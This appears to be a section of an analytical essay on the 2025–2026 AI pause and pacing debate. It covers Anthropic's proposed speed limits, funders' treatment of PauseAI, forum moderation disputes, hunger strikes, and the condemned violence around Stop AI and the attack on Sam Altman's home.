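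A pause should also be easier to check than a pacing agreement. An inspector who finds a large training run during a pause has found a violation, but under the agreement the inspector also has to judge whether the run came too soon. Evaluators therefore matter much more to Amodei's plan than to a pause, and he called them the key step for verifying any commitment.

Stop the AI Race's demand has a different weakness, since a single lab can release all the others by refusing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* made this objection in June, when Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did, and called the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept". Trazzi could reply that if every lab but one had promised, the public would know whom to blame.

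### Anthropic puts numbers on it

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. Eleven days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under the speed limit, the most concrete part of the proposal, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to make later models more capable.

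Anthropic promised to wait 14 days, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company had also delayed the start of its next big training run by at least six weeks, from November to January, and used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues.

The mathematician Olle Häggström compared the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In September he took Amodei to be offering to slow to 50 km/h, but he thought the only safe choice was to stop. After the second essay, he revised Amodei's offer from 50 to 85 km/h in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

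Some arithmetic supports him. Häggström supposed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of ability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days. But researchers would keep working during the waits, and METR had found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help as without it. Even if researchers lost all of that help during a wait, they would still make about half their usual progress. The six waits would therefore set Anthropic back by about six weeks, or less if its researchers kept using older models. On the same assumptions, Amodei's proposed law would delay a company by about six to nine months, still short of the "extra year or two" he had hoped for in September. The waits would matter more if AI came to do most of the research.

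Tech Trenches doubted that anyone could check even this much. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date. The company would decide for itself when its security was good enough to resume, and which research counted as safety work and was therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. Meanwhile, Anthropic had released new models ten days after the first essay and ten days before the listing.

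The listing gave Anthropic an obvious reason to look responsible. Alberto had already described one reading of the September essay as "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO". But Anthropic's October prospectus had also disclosed the training delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. Tech Trenches accepted that something had probably changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The shares rose by 7% or 8% on the morning of the second essay, but a major index was adding the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of pacing.

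The evaluators have produced more than the critics might have expected. METR began assessing Anthropic's models and safety practices after an agreement in October, and it published its finding about the speed of AI-assisted progress the next month. But Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the labs weren't giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

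### How supporters of a halt read the appeals

Soares was glad of the employees' letter but called it "decent by the standards of 2024". He objected to its opening, which says that a dramatically better future is possible but not guaranteed. He wrote that if experts disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2% or a 90% chance of collapsing, someone would close it immediately, and its engineers wouldn't begin by praising the commutes it might allow. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research runs out of control.

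Mowshowitz preferred Soares's sentence but supported the letter as written, because the word "stop" would have lost many signatures. Soares called "pace" a weasel word and Mowshowitz called it a very strong move, but both were describing its ambiguity. That ambiguity allowed Carroll, who could imagine an indefinite ban, to sign alongside an OpenAI colleague, Vie McCoy, who promised to fight to ensure that "we don't pause forever".

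Others were suspicious before the letter appeared. In June, Alex Amadori of ControlAI dismissed an earlier policy essay by Amodei because it proposed restricting the deployment of powerful AI but not its development worldwide. One of Amadori's colleagues had just published a post called "Anthropic did not call for a pause". Amodei confirmed this in November, writing that a pause was "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if he ever stopped believing they could.

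Mowshowitz wanted Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause binding on every relevant party, including China. This is the right question, because such a pause would remove the first reason and leave the other two. If Amodei said yes, he would differ from PauseAI mainly over feasibility. If he said no, pacing would be his alternative to a pause rather than a first step towards one. Mowshowitz suspected the answer was no. He also saw no explanation of how Amodei would find out, in time to stop, that safe development was impossible.

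Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 because he no longer trusted it, was more encouraged. He raised his estimate of the chance that the world would choose well, largely because of the letter. He and Soares could both be right, because a request too weak to prevent a disaster can still show that more people are willing to make a stronger request.

### Whether the protesters had any influence

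Axios wrote that the cause of slowing AI down had passed from sceptics, academics and opponents of data centres to the industry's own founders and chief scientists. The insiders didn't credit the protesters, although the change can look like vindication for them. None of the 70 public comments on the employees' letter mentions protests or protest groups. The signatories mostly wrote about competition and how fast AI was improving, and one called the Hugging Face attack an undeniable warning.

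Some of these employees distanced themselves from earlier campaigns. McCoy called this letter the first of its kind that seemed meaningfully reasonable. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines complained that many proposals for a pause would concentrate power in a few hands. Amodei linked to the 2023 open letter but said its idea had come too early.

The timing also does little to show whether the protests influenced the letter. The letter followed the July march by 17 days, but news of the Hugging Face attack came out in between and would have alarmed lab staff even if nobody had marched. Signatories who hoped to persuade the Trump administration also had good reason not to mention protesters who chant expletives at the labs. Elmore had predicted that moderates would take up the radicals' ideas and get the credit. The insiders' silence about the protests fits her prediction, but they would have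 been just as silent if the protests hadn't influenced them.

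## How funders and EA institutions treated pause groups

Campaigners need somebody to pay them, and in 2023 the largest funder in AI safety turned Elmore down.

### Open Philanthropy's refusal

Elmore's account of the refusal has grown harsher. In 2024, while asking for votes in a forum donation contest, she wrote that Open Philanthropy would not fund PauseAI US "for political reasons". By late 2025 she was saying that its staff had given her nonsensical reasons for not exploring a pause, and had lied to her and tried to make her feel stupid so that she would drop the idea. She said their real motive was to serve Anthropic. She didn't specify the reasons they had given her or explain how she had concluded that this was their motive.

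The closest thing to a reply is a general statement that a member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team posted in late 2024. It doesn't mention Elmore. The staff member wrote that Open Philanthropy declined the vast majority of the opportunities it saw, often because another funder would suit the project better, and that most outside guesses about its reasons were wrong. Open Philanthropy was very unsure how large the risk from AI was and what would reduce it, so most of its AI money had gone to developing talent and to basic research rather than to advocacy for specific measures.

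Elmore's project would have been an unusual grant on those terms, because she wanted to campaign for one specific measure and began as a lone organiser without a registered charity. But according to the same statement, Open Philanthropy's grantees regularly push for policies that nearly all the frontier labs oppose, so advocacy alone can't have ruled her out.

Elmore is right that the funder had ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, helped run the organisation until July 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *Holden Karnofsky is leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money through the foundation Good Ventures, invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021.

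Neither tie shows why Elmore was refused. Karnofsky spent part of 2023 on leave, with Alexander Berger as sole chief executive. He explained in *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy* that he wanted to help write safety standards that major labs were likely to sign. Someone with that plan has a reason not to fund protests against the labs, even if he doesn't care whether Anthropic succeeds. As for the investment, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the same funding round and is also the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Elmore names as one of PauseAI US's funders. His stake in Anthropic didn't stop him from supporting a campaign to halt it.

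Her earlier explanation, "political reasons", is easier to believe. Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of conservative AI policy advocacy, so politics limited Open Philanthropy's grants in at least one area. A commenter guessed that a group could also lose its grant by publicly criticising Good Ventures or Moskovitz.

The Center for AI Policy had similar trouble with donors, although it lobbied Congress for strong safety laws and didn't build its name around a pause. Its director, Green-Lowe, warned that it would have to shut down within 30 days because traditional donors would not keep it going. The usual donors may therefore have been wary of forceful lobbying in general. Their refusals are consistent with either caution about politics or a wish to protect the labs from strict laws.

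Nobody seems to dispute that Open Philanthropy refused funding, and its links to Anthropic are public. Elmore alleged that it refused for Anthropic's sake and lied about it, but she offered no document or witness at the time.

### What ordinary members did

Individual donors were more willing to give. Before PauseAI US existed, members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income to charity, made gifts of about $400 to $10,000 that helped Elmore quit her job. She also won a grant from Lightspeed, a smaller funder. Dickens published his reasons for supporting PauseAI US, and another forum user disclosed the $30,000 gift.

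The best count of support for pause groups comes from the EA Forum's 2024 donation election, in which 485 people ranked charities and the top three shared a fund of over $25,000. The figures below are from *2024 Donation Election Results* (2024).

| Charity | Voters who ranked it at all | Voters who ranked it first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA Animal Welfare Fund | 251 | 60 | Won a share |
| Shrimp Welfare Project | 260 | 36 | Won a share |
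| Rethink Priorities | 249 | 32 | Won a share |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 187 | 44 | Runner-up |
| PauseAI US | 166 | 43 | Runner-up |
| Wild Animal Initiative | 192 | 24 | Runner-up |

PauseAI US got more first-place votes than two of the winners but won nothing. The organisers repeatedly eliminated the charity with the fewest top votes and passed its supporters' votes to their next choice. PauseAI US received too few of these votes because people who weren't enthusiastic about it tended to leave it off their lists. Some actively disliked it. Of the 44 people who ranked every charity, ten put PauseAI US last, twice as many as for any other charity. One commenter thought these last places were mostly noise, but also a sign that a fair number of people considered the group harmful.

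The election compared support for an organisation with support for shrimp and malaria charities, so it is weak evidence about support for a pause. The voters were also self-selected, and Elmore had asked forum readers for their votes.

Scores on forum posts are even weaker evidence. In late 2024, the EA Forum's *PauseAI* topic page showed 141 points for Miller's explanation of why he had joined, 129 for the invitation to the October 2023 protests, 98 for Elmore's appeal for money and 24 for Samin's accusation against her. These scores favor PauseAI, but experienced users' votes count for more, and a reader may upvote a post for being clear or brave without agreeing with it. The total also hides disagreement. One of Elmore's angriest posts had three points after 60 people voted, a score that a post hardly anyone noticed could also have.

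Elmore had a better objection to these numbers. She thought that younger and less involved readers favored a pause, much as the public did, and that the opposition came from the professional core in the San Francisco Bay Area. If so, the votes don't measure grantmakers' views.

One commenter recalled that in 2019 effective altruism had more keen volunteers than it could use, and people wrote about the search for a "Task Y" that ordinary members could usefully take on. The commenter thought something like PauseAI should have been Task Y, and was sad that mainstream effective altruists had dismissed it.

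### The moderation dispute

Elmore's worst clash with the forum began with an argument about timing. A user called Denkenberger quoted the researcher Carl Shulman, who thought that a pause would do more good later and that pushing for one early would use up political capital. Elmore replied that Denkenberger was looking for permission to stay on "this corrupt be-the-problem strategy". He answered that he was still uncertain what to do and that her approach was a poor way to persuade people. She took his reply as an insult presented as advice.

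A member of the forum's staff then said that Denkenberger hadn't stated his own view of a pause before Elmore attacked him, and that accusations without evidence made the forum less safe for discussion. The staff member asked her to step back from the thread, and from others if she got frustrated. Elmore answered that the forum wasn't a safe space for her. She said she was one of its all-time top posters and got "snobby discouragement" on everything she wrote about a pause. She stopped commenting so she could keep her account.

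Elmore later described this as a reprimand for being upset that many readers were "the problem", and felt she had been told she couldn't make her case if it hurt people's feelings. One supporter argued that effective altruists had let polite debate replace political action, and that anyone hoping for a well-paid job at Anthropic had a reason to downvote her.

The exchange supports the forum's side. The staff member praised Elmore's posts, said they personally supported her work, and told her that, among other things, she could still accuse an organisation of harm if she gave some evidence, and hold powerful people to account. Denkenberger was defending a view about when to pause, not defending a lab. The message left Elmore free to attack Anthropic.

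The rule does restrict activists more than their opponents, though. Much of what Elmore wanted to say concerned people's motives, for which there is rarely good evidence, whereas people who defend working with the labs can easily do so politely. Even moderators who enforce civility in good faith can make the forum worse for a movement whose main complaint is complicity.

### "Not an EA organization"

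Some effective altruists were surprised when Elmore said that PauseAI is "not an EA organization". One pointed out that its American leader came from effective altruism, that supporters promoted it on the EA Forum, and that it worked on one of the movement's central concerns.

Elmore gave two reasons. First, PauseAI is a coalition for anyone who wants a pause, including artists who feel robbed and people who fear for their jobs or distrust AI companies, and she thought effective altruists would consider these the wrong reasons to want one. Second, she had come to feel that members of the EA community demanded a lot and contributed little. Earlier she had told forum readers that she still held EA principles and had come to PauseAI through them, so she was rejecting EA's institutions more than its ideas.

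A sympathetic reader thought some distance would help both sides. The reader warned that if effective altruists seemed to have too much influence over a campaign, people might suspect its popular support was fake.

### Demands for proof of impact

Elmore also stayed out of the 2025 donation election, mainly because her father was dying. She added that answering demanding questions during the previous year's contest had taken a great deal of time. Some people who read that discussion had donated separately, but she no longer thought persuading effective altruists was worth the effort. She planned to spend about $440,000 in 2026, with a staff of three, and hoped to raise $1 million.

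A reader then asked what PauseAI's successes and costs had been, and why Elmore was so confident if she had no numbers. Elmore had already argued in her post that such demands let people avoid asking whether a pause is right, because they can forget about the policy if they can make the organiser look incompetent.

That may describe some critics, but it doesn't answer a donor who likes the policy and wants to know whether this group advances it. The reader who asked also thought too few people tracked cost-effectiveness anywhere in AI safety, so the demand wasn't aimed only at protesters. Elmore has a fair complaint if funders make that demand only of protesters, since nobody can measure how much a research fellowship has lowered the risk of extinction either.

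In mid-2026, PauseAI Global warned that its money would last only until October. It said it needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. As evidence of its work, it cited briefings for more than 40 members of the German parliament, thousands of emails to politicians in 14 countries and around 200 volunteer applications a month. It could not count participation in its campaigns until it adopted a new emailing tool.

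Most of these figures measure activity. The best evidence of influence concerned Brando Benifei, who had helped lead the EU's AI Act through the European Parliament. PauseAI said its Brussels conference had led him to suggest conditional limits on developing AI beyond certain levels of capability. Suggesting limits is far from enacting them, but donors should want to hear about results like this.

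PauseAI also admitted that it might absorb money that would do more good elsewhere, and that this would be hard to detect. It proposed checking, among other things, whether its costs stayed in proportion to its results and whether its donors would otherwise fund other valuable work. Maxime Fournes, its chief executive, was nonetheless at least 80% confident that ten times the resources would produce a large and effective movement within two years. He cited the group's record on a small budget, but an organisation that runs cheaply when small may not do so as it grows.

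Elmore's reputation also hurt PauseAI Global with some donors, although she didn't run it. One commenter said nobody could judge PauseAI Global without knowing what PauseAI US had done, and that a brief note saying the two were separate was nowhere near enough. A staff member replied that the post was already very long and that more would follow. The commenter thought this read like customer service, and the staff member asked for a few days, saying they had joined only months earlier.

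### Whether institutions changed in 2026

Far more money went into public campaigning in 2026, though much of it wasn't for a pause. In February, the Future of Life Institute announced that it could spend up to $8 million on a campaign starting in five states (Hardin, 2026, *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*). That is more than 13 times what PauseAI Global had spent in three years. The institute had already supported pause groups, but this campaign was for regulation. A newer programme, the Frame Fellowship, trained people to explain AI on social media. Its organisers wrote in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that the field needed people who could reach the public "with trust and scale".

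A campaign called Irreplaceable would be stronger evidence of a change. According to Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign*, it launched on 28 August with veterans of the climate groups Sunrise Movement and 350.org, and called for AI to be paused and put under public control. On its careers page, Irreplaceable says it wants federal policy that spreads AI's economic benefits and prevents superintelligence that threatens human existence.

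Irreplaceable sponsored student walkouts across the United States on 20 October (Boston 25 News, *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development*, 2026). Organisers expected walkouts at more than 50 locations, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. The students WTXL interviewed were mostly worried about surveillance and jobs.

Protos, which mainly covers cryptocurrency and is openly hostile to effective altruism, reported two links between Irreplaceable and the Center for AI Safety. The Atlantic had identified Jeremy Ornstein, a strategist for the campaign, as also working for the Center. In August, the founder of an AI safety fellowship had introduced its new members to effective altruists and described Irreplaceable as originating from the Center. The dates and details of this announcement match the Frame Fellowship's post *Meet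 the Fellows*. Irreplaceable's careers page names no parent organisation or funder, and Protos found no donors listed on its other public pages. The shared employee is reasonably well reported, but the claim that the Center created the campaign relies on Protos's account of one announcement and needs confirmation from either organisation.

If the Center did create the campaign, it had gone from asking in 2023 only that extinction risk be a global priority to starting a mass campaign for a freeze. That wouldn't show that Coefficient Giving had changed its position. Protos also quoted a sceptic who called the campaign astroturfing. The sympathetic reader of Elmore's comments had warned about that suspicion.

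PauseAI didn't obviously benefit. Irreplaceable was offering organisers $2,000 a week to coordinate about a dozen major campuses each. At that rate, organisers for its target of more than 100 colleges would cost around $18,000 a week, about twice PauseAI US's entire weekly budget.

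## Where the community draws the line on disruption and violence

PauseAI forbids illegal action. By its account, quoted in Transformer, two members, Kirchner and Reichstadter, left to start Stop AI because PauseAI's leaders wouldn't let them take illegal direct action. Morgan (2026) wrote in UnHerd that the two men had bonded over civil resistance. Stop AI forbids violence but not lawbreaking.

### Interrupted talks and a padlocked door

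People in effective altruism have had trouble telling PauseAI and Stop AI apart. In one forum discussion, a commenter blamed PauseAI for a protest during a talk by the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, then withdrew the claim after a friend said it was Stop AI. Elmore complained that Stop AI's founders had "basically" stolen PauseAI's name after she threw them out. The commenter also had the wrong speaker. The February 2025 talk was by Neil Buddy Shah of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who also ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity.

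The Stop AI protester who called Shah a murderer also insulted the audience. Two months later, a protester shouted during an event with Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the 2023 call for a pause. Stop AI has also criticised Yudkowsky on social media. Some of the community's hostility to disruption may therefore come from having been its target, and people who disliked these disruptions might mind less if the same protesters interrupted a sales conference.

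Stop AI's blockades targeted OpenAI. On 22 February 2025, members chained and padlocked the front door of its San Francisco office and sat down in front of it. One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher from Berkeley, now 69. According to International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*, a jury convicted her in June 2026 of offences including trespassing and interfering with a business, and she began a seven-day jail sentence in August.

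Kaufmyn's defence was necessity, the argument that a person may break a law to prevent a much greater harm. Courts usually require that the harm be imminent and that no adequate lawful alternative exist. The second requirement was hard to meet because the police had told the protesters they could continue from the pavement nearby. Anyone who defends an illegal protest by calling AI an emergency will face the same difficulty, even if the jury shares their fear.

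Stuart Russell testified for Kaufmyn. He argued that developers should have to give rigorous safety guarantees before making AI more capable, and said she had "stood up for her beliefs and is being punished". Russell has also spoken at a PauseAI conference, so he evidently doesn't shun people for breaking the law. But he was supporting her account of the danger, and it would be a stretch to read his testimony as a recommendation to chain doors shut.

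### Hunger strikes

A hunger strike is lawful and harms only the person fasting, yet it makes sympathisers uneasy in a way that a march doesn't. In September 2025, Reichstadter fasted outside Anthropic's office for 30 days, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He wanted the company to stop and to use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations. He also wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Trazzi made a much milder demand outside Google DeepMind, asking the company to halt if the others did.

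Trazzi reported at the time that some lab employees encouraged him. He soon fainted, and two doctors advised him to stop. A San Francisco Standard reporter watched Reichstadter coach Denys Sheremet, who was still fasting in London, on what to take. Admirers are in an awkward position because their praise may encourage a hunger striker to continue for longer than is safe.

The fasts probably didn't change the companies' behaviour. Neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded, according to Morgan, and Futurism's *Protestors Outside Anthropic Warn of AI That Keeps Improving Itself* noted that the strike had failed to pause the development of Claude, though that was a lot to expect of three protesters. Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge did cover them, and Trazzi went on to organise the San Francisco march of March 2026, which Reichstadter joined. Hassabis's remark in January about a collective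 pause was close to what Trazzi had wanted from him, but Hassabis may well have held that view before the fasts began.

Elliot Callender, 22, began a new hunger strike outside Anthropic on 23 November 2026, four days after the company's shares started trading. He objected to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, he asked Anthropic to stop this work, spend all its money lobbying for a treaty between two countries, and warn its users directly about its product. He also wanted Californians to call Governor Newsom and request a legislative session on the subject. Another protester had joined him by the third day.

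Callender openly intended the fast to work through publicity, saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to keep going for 40 days or more. A newly listed company may care more about bad press than it did a year earlier. On the eighth day, Amodei proposed his speed limit on self-improving AI. Anthropic had been working on pacing since at least September, which weakens the case for crediting the fast.

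### The threats of November 2025

The hardest test of Stop AI's rule against violence came from one of its founders. In autumn 2025 the group elected a new leader, Matthew Hall, known as Yakko, and then began to talk less exclusively about extinction. Hall felt obliged to warn people but thought that "when people get too scared they just kind of shut down". Morgan reports that Kirchner, apparently frustrated by the softer message, stormed out of a planning session that November.

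The main source for what followed is Stop AI's own statement, which said that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group feared an attack on OpenAI's staff, so it told the authorities and the AI companies. OpenAI then locked down its offices.

PauseAI US quickly said that it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded. The statement was carefully worded, because PauseAI had organised the February 2024 protest at OpenAI with Kirchner before Stop AI existed. Nothing about that protest suggested violence, and it would be unfair to blame its other organisers for what he allegedly said 21 months later.

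Émile Torres, a prominent critic of effective altruism, had warned earlier in 2025 that people in the AI safety community might start talking about force or targeted killings, and mostly blamed Yudkowsky's writing. The alleged threats partly support that warning, since fear of extinction was Stop AI's reason for existing. But they came from a member of Stop AI, a group that Torres had publicly supported and that was hostile to Yudkowsky and much of the AI safety community. Torres, too, denounced the member's actions.

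### The attack on Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old community college student from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. Prosecutors say he went there within an hour of the attack, threatened to burn the building down and told guards he wanted to kill everyone inside. The U.S. Attorney's Office alleges in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that he had travelled to California to kill Altman.

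Authorities say Moreno-Gama was also carrying a document with the names and addresses of other AI executives. They say he wrote that if he was going to call on others to kill, he "must lead by example" (Associated Press, 2026). Police later arrested two other people over shots fired at the same house, but reportedly found no connection with him.

He faces two prosecutions. The details below come from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* and Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026).

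| | State case | Federal case |
|---|---|---|
| Charges | Eight, including two of attempted murder and one of attempted arson | Attempted destruction of property with explosives; possession of an unregistered firearm, a legal term that covers petrol bombs |
| Possible sentence | 19 years to life | Up to 20 years for the first charge and 10 for the second |
| Progress | Not-guilty plea in May; preliminary hearing set for 19 August | First court appearance in May |

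A judge ordered him to stay in jail until trial. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" because the fire injured nobody, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). In July, she said he had been in acute psychosis and was now receiving treatment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, under which some defendants get treatment instead of a trial, but the defence was not pursuing it for now.

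It is also unclear whether he acted alone. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported in June that police were looking for a young woman who had called his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. They thought she might have been involved, but the call is weak evidence of a conspiracy.

Moreno-Gama's link to PauseAI was the group's public Discord server, where he reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years. He called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after the war on thinking machines in the Dune novels. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for". Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that violence and intimidation had no place in the debate about AI.

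Many people outside the community were delighted by the attack. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* collected Reddit and Instagram comments, some apparently posted under full names, that joked about the Molotov cocktail or asked where to contribute to bail. The article compares the commenters to fans of Luigi Mangione, whom many young people treated as a folk hero after the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024. People can want to see a billionaire attacked without having any opinion about superintelligence, so AI executives would probably still face some danger even if nobody talked about extinction.

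### Whether warnings of extinction invite violence

Fear of AI could lead to violence because a young man who becomes convinced that one company is about to kill everybody may see burning down its offices as the lesser evil. Transformer's article compares this to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a person can pull a lever to kill one stranger and save several others. Moreno-Gama's alleged writings warned of "impending extinction", so extinction was at least the threat he focused on. It is harder to say how much that fear caused, because somebody in a psychotic episode might have fixed on a different threat.

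Transformer's best counterexample is climate change. Activists have told the public for decades that the planet's future is at stake, and attacks on oil executives haven't risen in proportion. This is decent evidence that frightening messages alone seldom produce attackers. But the risk is greater with AI for two reasons. Few climate activists say that everyone will die within a few years. Also, only a few companies train frontier models, while oil production is spread over many companies and countries, so an angry person can more easily identify targets in AI.

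Leaders of AI labs have also warned of the danger. Altman backed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Reichstadter justified his fast by pointing out that Anthropic's chief executive had admitted the danger. If fear of extinction radicalises people, asking PauseAI to stop its warnings would remove only a small part of that fear. If the labs stopped theirs too, they would be hiding what their staff believe from the people at risk.

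The Center for AI Safety had warned that AI might cause extinction, but in 2025 it drew a line between such warnings and suggestions about what an angry person would be justified in doing. It hired John Sherman, a podcaster, to run its public engagement that year, then parted ways with him a little over two weeks later because clips had emerged in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to walk to the labs and burn them down. Sherman said he regretted the language and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

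PauseAI Global later took a stricter position than that. When it withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership, it treated attacks on people's character as incompatible with nonviolence. Elmore's talk of traitors and future trials describes punishment by courts, and she leads a group that forbids lawbreaking, but readers who already hate the labs may overlook the reference to courts.

### Whether a lawful movement makes violence less likely

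Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of the community raising the alarm before building a broad movement where frightened people could do something useful. On this view, people turn to violence partly because they feel helpless. Sherman now says his task is more to persuade people that they can make a difference than that superintelligence is bad.

The Kirchner episode offers some evidence that activist groups can restrain members who might turn violent. By Stop AI's account, a fellow member kept him from buying weapons and the group alerted the police. Someone who had reached the same conclusions alone would have had no colleague to stop him. However, the group had also brought together people who found PauseAI too timid. A movement that expels its most impatient members protects its reputation, but it can leave them associating only with each other.

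Moreno-Gama's case seems to be a counterexample, because he had found a lawful movement and allegedly attacked anyway. His lawyer said he had publicly advocated "peaceful measures" against the danger. But posting occasionally in a public chat room is very different from belonging to a local chapter where people would notice that he was unwell.

The effect of growth on violence also depends on whether a campaign frightens new people or organises people who were already afraid. If it makes ten times as many people afraid of AI and halves the chance that any one of them turns violent, the expected number of attackers rises fivefold. If it halves that chance without making more people afraid, the number falls by half. The second case is plausible because ChatGPT, the labs' own statements and the news had frightened many people before a protester reached them, but nobody has measured which case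 is closer to the truth.

### Why people who call it an emergency reject drastic acts

Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, published *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) on the tenth day of Callender's fast. The article described a gap between AI safety advocates' claims about how urgent the problem is and their openness to drastic measures. Outsiders often read this gap as a sign that the advocates don't believe what they say.

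The case against violence is straightforward. The trolley problem assumes that pulling the lever saves people, but an attack on an executive would leave the models, computers, staff and rival companies in place. Even when OpenAI's board lawfully removed Altman in 2023, he was back within days. PauseAI wants governments to sign and enforce a treaty, and a movement that officials associate with firebombs is unlikely to get one. Research on extreme tactics suggests that it would also lose public support.

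PauseAI's condemnation wisely didn't depend on any of these calculations. A rule against violence that allows exceptions when the danger seems great enough would restrain everyone except the most frightened people, who are the ones it has to restrain. They may also be wrong about the danger, or ill.

The gap is harder to defend for acts that hurt nobody else. Researchers who think there is a 10% chance of extinction could resign, fast, or sit in front of a door and accept a week in jail, as Kaufmyn did. Many would say they do more good by continuing their work, and some may be right. But that depends on how much their work achieves, and Callender and Kaufmyn can fairly ask for evidence of it.
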